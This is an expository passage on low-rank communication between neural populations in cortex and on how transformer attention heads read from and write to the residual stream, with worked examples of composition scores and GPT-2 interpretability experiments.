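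Barbosa and colleagues first trained a model of A1 on a similar task. The model relied on separate groups of neurons for the two contexts. Each neuron's output is an S-shaped function of its input, tanh(x), and the context signal pushes one group onto the flat part of the curve. The slope of tanh(x) is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.07 at x = 2, so a small change in the sound affects a neuron's output about 14 times less when the context signal has moved its input from 0 to 2.

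The model predicted that neurons would fire more before the sound in the context where their gain was low. Of 130 recorded A1 neurons, 48 fired less before the sound in the location context and 36 fired less in the pitch context. Each group passed on the relevant sound mainly in the context where it had fired less beforehand, and this selectivity was stronger than in randomly chosen groups. Barbosa and colleagues had not used these recordings to train the model, so the result is good evidence for the gating mechanism.

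They then connected the A1 model to a model of the prefrontal cortex by one rank-one link in each direction. The prefrontal model stores the context and sends it to A1, and A1 sends back the selected sound. The strongest shared dimension in A1 in one context was perpendicular to the strongest in the other, even though the connections never changed. It involved one group of neurons in the first context and the other group in the second. An experimenter who saw only the activity could easily mistake this for the brain opening a new channel.

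Barbosa and colleagues chose the rank of these links, so the model assumes low-dimensional interaction. It predicts perpendicular subspaces, and they suggest testing this with simultaneous recordings from both areas. Even in the model, canonical correlation analysis mixed the feedforward and feedback signals, so a measured subspace might not correspond to either link.

A source can also change what a fixed link transmits without rotating any activity patterns. *Measuring Stimulus Information Transfer Between Neural Populations through the Communication Subspace* (Weiss and Coen-Cagli, 2024) uses linear Fisher information, which measures how well the best linear decoder could distinguish two similar stimuli. For independent neurons, it is the sum over neurons of the squared difference in average response divided by the variance. Suppose the average responses of two independent source neurons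 differ by 1 and 2 spikes between the stimuli, and each neuron has a variance of 1. The source then contains 1 + 4 = 5 units of information. If the target reads only the first neuron, it receives 1 unit. Halving that neuron's variance doubles this to 2 without changing the connections or average responses.

### Measurements that would separate the circuits

The rank of a single fit can't distinguish these circuits, but the measured relation should respond differently in each one to an intervention or a change in conditions.

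| Circuit | Measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A few relay neurons | Silence the relay while recording both areas | Prediction between the areas disappears |
| Low-rank direct connections | Map the synapses between the two populations | A few patterns account for most of the connection strengths |
| Unstable receiver | Produce the same source activity repeatedly | The target's large-scale activity differs each time |
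| Wandering bursts | Fit separate maps during and between coinciding bursts | The subspace is clear only during bursts |
| Feedback between areas that normalize | Weaken the feedback | Prediction gets worse between areas and better within the source, at the same rank |
| Gain gating | Silence the area that supplies the context | The subspace stops changing with context |

Some of these results could occur together because the circuits are compatible. Barbosa and colleagues, for example, combine gain gating with low-rank links. Silencing experiments would also need care, because removing an area's input to its target can change the target's dynamics as well as the signal under test. For direct connections, stimulating private patterns, as described earlier, would complement a synaptic map. A low-rank link should block those patterns for every stimulus, whereas in the model of Pal and colleagues,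 images that excite a wider range of neurons should increase the number of predictive dimensions.

Clark and Beiran suggest applying their theory to connectomes, detailed maps of neurons and their synapses, which exist for the fly and for parts of the mammalian cortex. Researchers would approximate the connections between regions as low-rank and compare the theory's predicted activity with recordings. A real weight matrix will almost certainly have full rank because synapses vary irregularly in strength, so the usefulness of the approximation depends on whether a few patterns account for most of the matrix and whether the rest affects what the circuit does.

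*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examined trained artificial networks in which a low-rank core of connections generated the dominant activity. The networks also needed higher-rank connections to locate things accurately and handle unfamiliar inputs. These connections were within one network, so the finding may not apply to links between cortical areas. If it does, a regression on responses to a few gratings would probably miss connections that contribute little to V2's variance but matter when the animal sees something new.

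## How attention heads read from and write to the residual stream

Researchers have to infer the map between two populations of neurons from recordings of their activity. In a transformer, the corresponding maps are weight matrices that anyone with a copy of the model can inspect. We can calculate which directions a component responds to before running the model on any text.

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many researchers still use as a test case, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) of 3,072 neurons, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final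 matrix converts each vector into a score for every possible next token.

### The residual stream

The heads and neurons of a standard transformer don't replace the vector they receive. They add their outputs to it, so the vector at each token position is a running sum:

x = token vector + position vector + outputs of all earlier components

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between components. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. A vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still part of the sum in layer 10 unless another component adds its negative. Any component can therefore affect any later one without a dedicated connection. Heads in the same layer cannot affect each other this way because they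 all read the stream before any of them writes to it.

Some newer models use "hyper-connections", which keep several parallel streams and mix them between layers (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026). Analyses that assume a single running sum don't transfer directly to these models.

### What one head computes

At each position, an attention head gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it. In GPT-2 small, this takes four steps.

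1. Multiply the current token's stream vector by the query matrix W_Q, which gives a query of 64 numbers. Multiply the stream vector of every available token by the key matrix W_K, which gives each token a key of 64 numbers.
2. Take the dot product of the query with each key, and divide by 8, the square root of 64. A function called softmax converts these scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1.
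3. Multiply each token's stream vector by the value matrix W_V, which gives each token a value of 64 numbers. Average the values using the attention weights.
4. Multiply the average by the output matrix W_O, which turns 64 numbers back into 768, and add the result to the current token's stream.

In a toy example, the residual stream has four dimensions, and each of a head's queries, keys and values is a single number. The head reads its query from the first coordinate of the stream, its key from the second and its value from the third, and it writes its output to the fourth.

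| | Current token | Earlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Stream vector | (1, 3, 2, 5) | (0, 5, 6, 2) |
| Key | 3 | 5 |
| Score (query of 1 × key) | 3 | 5 |
| Attention weight | 12% | 88% |
| Value | 2 | 6 |

The weighted average of the values is 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 6, or about 5.5, so the head adds (0, 0, 0, 5.5) to the current token's stream.

Elhage and colleagues simplify this by combining the four matrices into two. Apart from the division by 8, the score between the current token i and an available token j is

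xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

and the head writes the weighted average of W_OV xⱼ over the available tokens, where W_OV = W_O W_V. As Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, put it, the query-key matrix captures where information comes from and the output-value matrix captures what information moves. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream.

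Only the two products affect what the head does. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves every attention score unchanged, just as different factors of a reduced-rank regression can give the same predictions. Models that use rotary position encoding, such as the Pythia family, also rotate each query and key according to its token's position, so the query-key map varies with the distance between tokens.

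### The rank limit

The output-value matrix of a GPT-2 head is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything the head copies passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. The query-key matrix has the same limit because the head compares tokens using queries and keys of 64 numbers each.

The rows of W_V span the head's value read subspace, which has at most 64 dimensions. The null space of W_V has at least 704 dimensions, and changes to the stream along them don't affect what the head copies. They could still affect where it attends, because the query and key matrices have their own read subspaces. The three read subspaces together cover at most 192 dimensions, which leaves at least 576 that the head doesn't read. The columns of W_O span its write subspace, which also has at most 64 dimensions.

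These limits apply to a single head. A layer has 12 heads, and 12 × 64 = 768, so together their value read subspaces could cover the entire stream. The layer would then have no null space, even though each head has a large one.

Each MLP neuron is more restricted than a head. It takes the dot product of the stream with one read direction, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of one write direction to the stream. But each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a layer's neurons could together read from and write to every dimension.

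Before a head or neuron reads the stream, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales each number by a learned factor. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) combines the subtraction and the learned factors with the read weights, since both are fixed linear operations. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so a head or neuron can read at most 767 dimensions.

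The division is different because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector. If an earlier component's write doubles the standard deviation, a later head reads everything else at half strength, even if the write lies entirely in that head's null space, the set of directions it doesn't read.

A direction in a component's read subspace has no effect on that component if the residual stream has no activity along it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give this as one reason that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. The weight matrices determine which directions a component can read, but you have to run the model to find the activity along them.

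### Query, key and value composition

Researchers say two heads compose when the earlier head's output changes what the later head does. That output can enter the later head through its queries, keys or values. In the toy example, suppose an earlier head has added something to the stream before our head reads it.

| Addition by the earlier head | Type of composition | Attention weight on the earlier token | Amount our head writes |
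|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 88% | 5.5 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) to the current token | query | 98% | 5.9 |
| (0, −4, 0, 0) to the earlier token | key | 12% | 2.5 |
| (0, 0, 3, 0) to the earlier token | value | 88% | 8.2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 7) to either token | none | 88% | 5.5 |

Query and key composition change where the later head attends. To separate them in general, write w for the earlier head's contribution at each position and x for the rest of the stream. The later head's score then expands into four terms:

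(xᵢ + wᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (xⱼ + wⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + xᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ

The term with only wⱼ is key composition, and the term with only wᵢ is query composition. In the last term, the earlier head contributes to both the query and the key.

The induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models, is an example of key composition. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and treat each name as one token. At "Lovelace", an earlier head writes to the residual stream that the previous token was "Ada", and a later head reads this information into its key. At the second "Ada", the later head's query matches that key, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it a more likely next token. Without the earlier head, the key at "Lovelace" would not identify the token before it.

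In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) study a case of query composition. In a prompt such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", earlier heads write a signal that turns a later head's attention away from "John", so that the later head copies "Mary" instead.

In value composition, the later head passes on what the earlier head wrote. If the earlier head gives token A a weight of 0.8 when writing at token B, and the later head gives B a weight of 0.5 when writing at token C, then A's contribution reaches C with a weight of 0.4. The product of the two heads' output-value matrices determines what information from A reaches C. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and output-value matrix, also of rank at most 64.

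### The composition score

Composition depends on how far the earlier head's write subspace overlaps the later head's read subspace. The rank of the product of the later head's reading matrix and the earlier head's writing matrix is too crude a measure of this overlap. The forum post *formalizing composition* points out that trained weights are messy enough that matrices almost always have the highest rank their shape allows. For two GPT-2 heads, this product will nearly always have rank 64, even if the heads are unrelated.

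Elhage and colleagues instead compare the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. If W is the writing matrix and R is the reading matrix, the composition score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W is the earlier head's output-value matrix. R is the later head's W_QK for key composition, the transpose of W_QK for query composition, and W_OV for value composition. Wang extends the score to neurons and to the model's input and output matrices, and calls it the coupling coefficient.

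For key composition, R is the whole query-key matrix rather than W_K alone, because a key direction affects attention only if some query can match it. The fourth term of the expansion doesn't need a separate score, because Wang proves that its normalized size can't exceed either the query score or the key score.

The score has a simple geometric meaning. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction, multiplies the result by a gain, and writes along another direction. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. Let the parts of R read directions vₖ with gains σₖ, and let the parts of W write directions aₗ with gains sₗ. A signal that leaves W through part l and enters R through part k has its size multiplied by σₖ sₗ cos θₖₗ, where θₖₗ is the angle between aₗ and vₖ. Because the parts are perpendicular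 at the far ends, their squared sizes simply add up:

‖RW‖² = Σ σₖ² sₗ² cos² θₖₗ

In the same way, ‖R‖² is the sum of the σₖ² and ‖W‖² is the sum of the sₗ². Dividing gives

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ

where pₖ is σₖ² as a share of the reader's total and qₗ is sₗ² as a share of the writer's total. The products pₖqₗ add up to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines and lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the directions the writer amplifies most line up with the directions the reader amplifies most.

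Suppose a writer and a reader share a three-dimensional stream. The writer writes along (1, 0, 0) with gain 2 and along (0, 1, 0) with gain 1, so its shares are 4/5 and 1/5. The reader reads along (0.6, 0, 0.8) with gain 3 and along (0, 1, 0) with gain 1, so its shares are 9/10 and 1/10. The first directions of the two have a cosine of 0.6, the second directions are identical, and the other two pairings are perpendicular. Then

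C² = 9/10 × 4/5 × 0.36 + 1/10 × 1/5 × 1 = 0.28

and C is about 0.53. Changing only the gains changes the score a great deal, although the two subspaces stay the same.

| Writer's gains | Reader's gains | C² | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The score is 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide. For two neurons, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction. But if a head reads exactly the 64 directions that another head writes, with equal gains, C² is 1/64 and C is 0.125. Two neurons whose directions are about 83 degrees apart get the same score. A low score can therefore mean either a poor match or a good match spread over many directions.

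Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the score can reflect a few strong directions more than the overall overlap. They use the projection kernel, which ignores gains. It takes a set of perpendicular axes for each subspace and adds up the squared cosines between the two sets. The total is 64 when two 64-dimensional subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example above, it is 1.36 for every set of gains. The kernel measures shared geometry better, but it counts a direction that a head barely uses as much as the head's strongest one.

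Neither measure depends on the signals being transmitted. The size of RW corresponds to the strength of the transmitted signal only if the writer's input varies equally in every direction. Wu and Pillow's example with two connections showed that the connection with the smaller weight can transmit the stronger signal if its input fluctuates enough.

### The chance level

Two unrelated heads still overlap a little, so we have to compare their score, C, with what chance would produce. The squared cosines between a random direction in d dimensions and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of such numbers, so if we rotate one side at random, it averages exactly 1/d, whatever the gains. For GPT-2 small that is 1/768, or a C of about 0.036. Even a score of 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a square 12 times the chance level.

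In the three-dimensional example, C² averages 1/3 for randomly oriented pairs. The pairs with C² of 0.28 and 0.14 therefore communicate less than random pairs do on average, even though one of their directions matches perfectly.

The gains do affect how widely C² varies around its average. C² varies a lot when each side has one dominant direction, and not at all when one side has equal gains over the whole stream. Wang derives this spread exactly, so we can judge how unusual an individual pair is. Elhage and colleagues had subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

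### Training and the choice of directions

The limit of 64 follows from the shape of the matrices, so it also holds for an untrained model with random weights. What a GPT-2 head copies depends on at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions regardless of what the model has learned, just as V1 activity can predict 29 recorded V2 neurons along at most 29 dimensions regardless of how the two areas interact. It would be more informative to find that two heads communicate through far fewer than 64 directions, or that their subspaces align much better or worse than chance.

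Low rank doesn't make communication between components private. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, a random 64-dimensional read subspace captures on average a twelfth (64/768) of the squared length of any vector. An untrained head would therefore pick up a little of whatever every earlier component writes. To avoid this completely, a head would have to read only from directions perpendicular to those writes.

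The residual stream is too small for every head to have its own perpendicular subspace. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, enough for only 12 perpendicular subspaces of the 64 dimensions each head uses, and the model has 144 heads. It also has 36,864 neurons, or 48 for every dimension of the stream. Heads can reduce the overlap by concentrating their gain on a few directions, and different components can use the same direction on different texts. Models can also use superposition, representing more features than the stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference.

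## Which channels trained transformers use

Researchers studied which channels training produces by first examining pairs of heads they already knew to interact, and later scoring every pair in a model.

### One-dimensional signals in GPT-2

Merullo and colleagues started from three pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, one for each type of composition. The composition score didn't distinguish these pairs from other pairs, and it was often no higher for heads known to interact than for random ones.

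They therefore used singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into its 64 rank-one parts, and scored each part separately, because a head's overall score can hide one high-scoring part. The square of a head's score is the gain-weighted average of its parts' squared scores. If all the parts have equal gain and one has a squared score ten times that of the others, that part raises the head's squared score by only 14%, which is easy to miss.

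The query composition example uses the prompt about John and Mary. Four "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 write the signal that turns the attention of head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) away from "John". Head 9.9 is a "mover head", which copies whatever it attends to. In each inhibition head, one or two parts scored far above the rest. The leading part of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. In the value composition example, a head that detects repeated tokens reached the inhibition heads mainly through two parts.

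Merullo and colleagues tested whether these parts matter by deleting them from the weights one at a time and measuring the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". This difference averages about 0.7 in the intact model. Deleting the best-scoring part of one inhibition head usually lowered the difference by 7 to 14%, although for one of the four heads the deletion had little effect. Small effects are expected when four heads send similar signals.

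A second test kept one part of each inhibition head and deleted the other 63. Keeping the best-scoring part left a difference of about 0.3, but keeping the one with the largest gain left only 0.04. The direction a head amplifies most therefore poorly predicted what the mover head reads.

They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along its best-scoring direction, and varied the vector's length and sign. At one extreme, the vector turned the mover head away from whichever name came first, and at the other extreme it turned the head away from the second. The signal therefore encodes position in the list and doesn't depend on the names. Random heads and other parts of the same heads had no such effect.

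Finally, they swapped the activity along these directions between minimally different prompts. On average, this removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, and it reversed the choice in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures for a direction optimized specifically for this task were 111.5% and 45.1%. The swap results agree with those from the deletions and replacements, which matters because swaps of this kind can mislead.

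### A limit on longer lists

Selecting among more than two items takes more than one direction. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one object missing, and the model had to name the missing object. They set many combinations of values for the activity along three inhibition directions. Each region of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to a particular position in the list. The regions shrank as the list grew, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

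Setting the activity in this subspace to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The experimenters supplied the correct position, so the result shows that later components can use the signal, but not that the model could have computed it. The subspace's limited room is probably one reason GPT-2 does badly on long lists.

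In a search of the weights for other parts that match the mover head, the leading part of head 8.3 had the highest score of any head. Deleting that part changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. Adding a large multiple of its direction to the residual stream raised the mover head's average attention to the token that head 8.3 attends to, but only from 9% to 12%, and the effect was inconsistent. A high score therefore shows that two heads could communicate, but not how much they do or what the signal is for.

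### Why copying may need a wider channel

Key composition did not show the same pattern. Merullo and colleagues examined head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and head 5.5, an induction head that uses head 4.11's output to copy from earlier text. They found that no single part of head 4.11 stood out.

Work on a smaller model suggests a reason. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find an item in a list and return its label. The first layer copies each item to the position of its label, and the second compares the copied items with the item being looked up. They proved that in a simplified version of the model, the weights for this comparison are a multiple of the identity matrix, which has full rank. The comparison has to use every dimension in which items can differ.

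The signal "avoid the first name" has few possible values, so one dimension can carry it. An induction head has to identify which of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens came before, and one dimension can't reliably separate that many. The channel to the induction head's keys may therefore be strong but spread over many of the 64 available directions, in which case splitting the matrix into parts would hide it.

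### Scoring every pair

Wang scored every pair of components in seven models, including 633 million pairs in GPT-2 small. The table shows the percentage of head pairs whose squared score is at least two standard deviations above or below chance.

| Model | Key composition, above / below | Query composition, above / below | Value composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
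| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In untrained models, only 2 or 3% of pairs fall on either side, so training produces nearly all of this structure. But when most pairs score above chance, such a score is weak evidence of a dedicated channel. Trained heads tend to use some directions of the stream more than others, and any two heads that use the same ones will score well. Wang therefore also compared each pair with other pairs of the same type and the same distance between layers. About 4% of the possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 small (1,051 of 28,512) stood out by this stricter standard.

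For every induction head in GPT-2 small, including 5.5, head 4.11 had the highest key composition score of any head. This result and the lack of a dominant part are consistent with a channel that is strong but spread over many dimensions.

In value composition, most pairs overlap less than chance in every model. Wang calls these pairs avoidant and leaves the reason open. They appear late in training. In Pythia-160m, 7% of value pairs were below chance after 1,000 training steps, 45% after 4,000 and 63% at the end. A plausible explanation is that low overlap limits interference. A head that copies information from a token would otherwise also copy whatever earlier heads had written there. Most avoidant pairs still overlap, so low overlap reduces unwanted copying without eliminating it.

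The connections that stood out often skip layers. About 6% of head pairs in adjacent layers had one, compared with 14% of pairs ten layers apart. Wang also found 2,066 neuron pairs in GPT-2 small in which the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction have a cosine of at least 0.5, where chance predicts none. On ordinary text, the activity of these pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is one of the few places where Wang checks the map against activity. Elsewhere, the map shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given text.

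### Removing a community of heads

Wang then grouped the heads of GPT-2 small into communities with many connections among their members. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that behave most clearly as induction heads. To test this community's role in copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens, then the same 128 again. The first 128 are unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the repeated tokens almost perfectly.

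The measure is the loss in nats, which is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability the model assigns to the correct token. The loss averaged 12.61 in the first block and 0.21 in the second, so copying lowered it by 12.40 nats. Wang froze groups of heads at their average output and measured how much of this difference disappeared. Each control was the median result from five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer as the group being tested.

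| Heads frozen | Number | Copying lost | Random controls | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Other members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| All except the five induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Freezing head 4.11 removed 1.9% of copying and freezing the 24 other heads in the community removed 13.5%, but freezing all 25 removed 72.9%. This suggests that some of the 24 can take over when head 4.11 is frozen. The community therefore includes heads that copying depends on but that would be hard to find by testing one head at a time.

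The result is clear in GPT-2 medium (93.4%, compared with 2.0% for controls) but less clear elsewhere. In GPT-2 large, the controls removed 20 to 24%. In GPT-Neo, one set of random controls removed 97%, so we can't conclude anything about the community from that experiment. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Freezing it removed 97.1% of copying, compared with 2.9% for freezing the same number of heads outside it. But Wang couldn't match the control heads by layer without drawing half of them from the community.

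This experiment supports the map as a way to find heads that work together. It doesn't test the channels between them, because freezing a head removes its whole output, including anything it writes outside the overlapping directions. Merullo and colleagues tested channels more directly by deleting single parts, but only for a few heads.

### Deleting two dimensions from the stream

Wang next looked for directions that many heads share. Wang scored each direction of the stream by adding up how strongly it couples to every head's query, key, value and output matrices and to the model's input and output matrices. From the ten highest-scoring directions, Wang chose the two that relate most to a token's position and least to its identity, because induction depends on position. Wang then deleted both from the stream before every layer and before the final output.

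The table compares this with deleting the two largest principal components of the stream's activity. Each cell gives the share of copying lost, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Two largest principal components |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, 1.6 nats | 87.4%, 7.0 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, 3.4 nats | 88.5%, 7.7 nats |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, 1.3 nats | 86.6%, 3.4 nats |
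| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, 8.1 nats | 42.0%, 3.8 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, 9.7 nats | 78.0%, 7.2 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, 8.6 nats | 84.5%, 8.2 nats |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of copying, so the chosen directions matter for copying. Wang calls them an "induction-critical subspace", but the loss on ordinary text makes it doubtful that they are specific to induction.

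A rise of 8.6 nats means that the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,400. Guessing uniformly among some 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so Pythia-6.9B had lost most of its ability to predict text. After the deletion, its loss was 16.8 nats on the first random block and 15.5 on the repeated one, both worse than uniform guessing, so copying disappeared as part of a general failure.

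The evidence that the deletion specifically affects copying is strongest in GPT-2 large, where the loss on the first block stayed at 12.5 nats while the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.3 to 10.3. But the loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.3 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of almost four. Some of that increase could come from lost copying, since ordinary text repeats itself. In GPT-2 small, lost copying explains at most about a third of the 1.6-nat increase on ordinary text, because freezing the 30-head community removed slightly more copying than the deletion did but raised the loss by only 0.51 nats.

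The comparison with principal components supports the same conclusion. In GPT-2 medium and large, deleting the principal components removed more copying than deleting Wang's directions, but did more general damage. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of the position signal removed 87.9% of copying and did 6.5 nats of general damage, which was more copying removed and less damage than with Wang's directions. These methods delete different planes, although the planes sometimes nearly share one direction. If removing any of several planes stops copying, none of them can be the only channel for it.

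Wang's method of deleting the two directions may also exaggerate their importance. When freezing heads, Wang kept each head's average output, reasoning that later components depend on it and that zeroing it does unrelated damage. But the subspace deletion zeroes everything along the two directions, including the average. If the stream is normally large along one of them, this also changes the standard deviation that layer normalization divides by, which rescales every other signal. A fairer test would remove only the variation along the two directions and keep the average.

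### How far heads share subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the overlap between subspaces with the projection kernel, which ignores gain. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream would score about 5.3 (64²/768) on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. The overlaps they found between the directions heads write to and the directions later heads read from differ clearly from this distribution.

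They tested whether high overlap picks out heads with known functions, using 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, mostly ones involved in the task with John and Mary. On a scale where 1 is perfect and an uninformative ranking would get roughly 0.25, the kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The kernel also did better in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. The kernel did worst on value composition, where it scored 0.289 and two general measures of matrix similarity scored above 0.4. The test gives credit only for finding heads that researchers have already labelled, so it may undervalue connections used for other tasks.

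The two measures agree well over all head pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Which pairs count as strongly connected therefore depends heavily on whether the measure accounts for gain.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also identified a hub, head 4.7, which reads from directions that many earlier heads write to and writes to directions that many later heads read. It attends mostly to its own position, so it mostly passes on information within the same token position. Since the residual stream already preserves what earlier heads wrote, it isn't clear what this relay adds.

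A channel can also span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces, chosen so that the model needs as few as possible on any given text. One query piece and one key piece together produced attention to recent tokens in most heads of a layer. Removing their interaction eliminated this attention in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Analyzing one head at a time would have split this single mechanism across several heads.

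The heads that shared this attention pattern did not copy the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the value read subspaces of these heads, giving more weight to directions in which the stream varied. These subspaces overlapped about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less, while the write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. They describe both effects as weak, and suggest that the layer splits the copying across heads so that it can move more information from the previous token than one head could.

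In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that heads with the same function tend to have overlapping subspaces. The two results may be compatible, because the second averages over query, key, value and output matrices. Heads could share the directions that determine where they attend while differing in what they copy.

Matches can be much closer in models trained on only one task. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that, in small transformers trained on modular addition, the subspace attention writes to overlaps almost completely with the one the next MLP reads from. These subspaces have 11 dimensions in a 128-dimensional stream, and the average cosine between their matched directions is 0.92, where random subspaces would give less than 0.3. The match was about as close in models that never showed grokking, the sudden improvement on new examples long after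 a model has fitted its training data. A language model's stream serves many tasks at once, so its components may have less freedom to align this closely.

### Directions that the output hardly reads

The last component to read the stream is the unembedding matrix, which produces the final scores. In GPT-2 small it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 scores, so its shape doesn't require a null space. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) nevertheless reports that the matrix's gains drop almost to zero after about the 755th of its 768 directions, so activity along the last dozen or so has little direct effect on the scores.

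Some neurons in GPT-2 write almost entirely to this near-null space and have unusually large write weights. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), earlier work found them by picking the six neurons that least affect how much the scores vary across tokens. They are called entropy neurons because they change how spread out the model's predictions are while hardly changing the order of the candidate tokens.

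These neurons can make the model less confident without changing the order of its predictions, because a large write increases the vector's standard deviation and layer normalization then shrinks every other signal. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If a neuron's write doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%.

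*Context Copying Modulation* also cites preliminary evidence that induction heads influence entropy neurons, which raises the possibility that these neurons help to regulate copying.

### How many dimensions the activity fills

A component's activity may fill fewer dimensions than its weights allow. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured how many dimensions of a layer's output the rest of the model needs. For attention outputs, 39.1% of the dimensions preserved more than 99% of the output's benefit to the model's predictions. Reaching the same threshold took 95.3% of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

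Attention output is therefore only relatively low-dimensional. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, 39.1% would be about 300 dimensions, far more than the one or two directions that link an inhibition head to a mover head. The study attributes much of the compression to the output matrices and suggests that the heads write to overlapping subspaces.

Other measures give lower counts. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a low stable rank for queries, keys and values in every layer of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, with queries and keys slightly lower than values. Stable rank is the total squared size of the activity divided by its squared size along the strongest direction. If one direction has a squared size of 10 and 90 others have 1 each, the stable rank is 100/10 = 10, even though the activity fills 91 dimensions. A single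 dominant direction can make stable rank low, so a low value doesn't mean the model could do without the other directions.

The count also depends on how much text the analyst includes. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how the tokens of a single multiple-choice prompt vary together in 14 language models. Most of the variance was in a few patterns in the middle layers, and it spread out again in later layers. Each pattern across tokens corresponds to one direction in the stream along which those tokens differ, so a stream that needs nearly all its dimensions over a large body of text can still concentrate its variance in a few directions on any one prompt.

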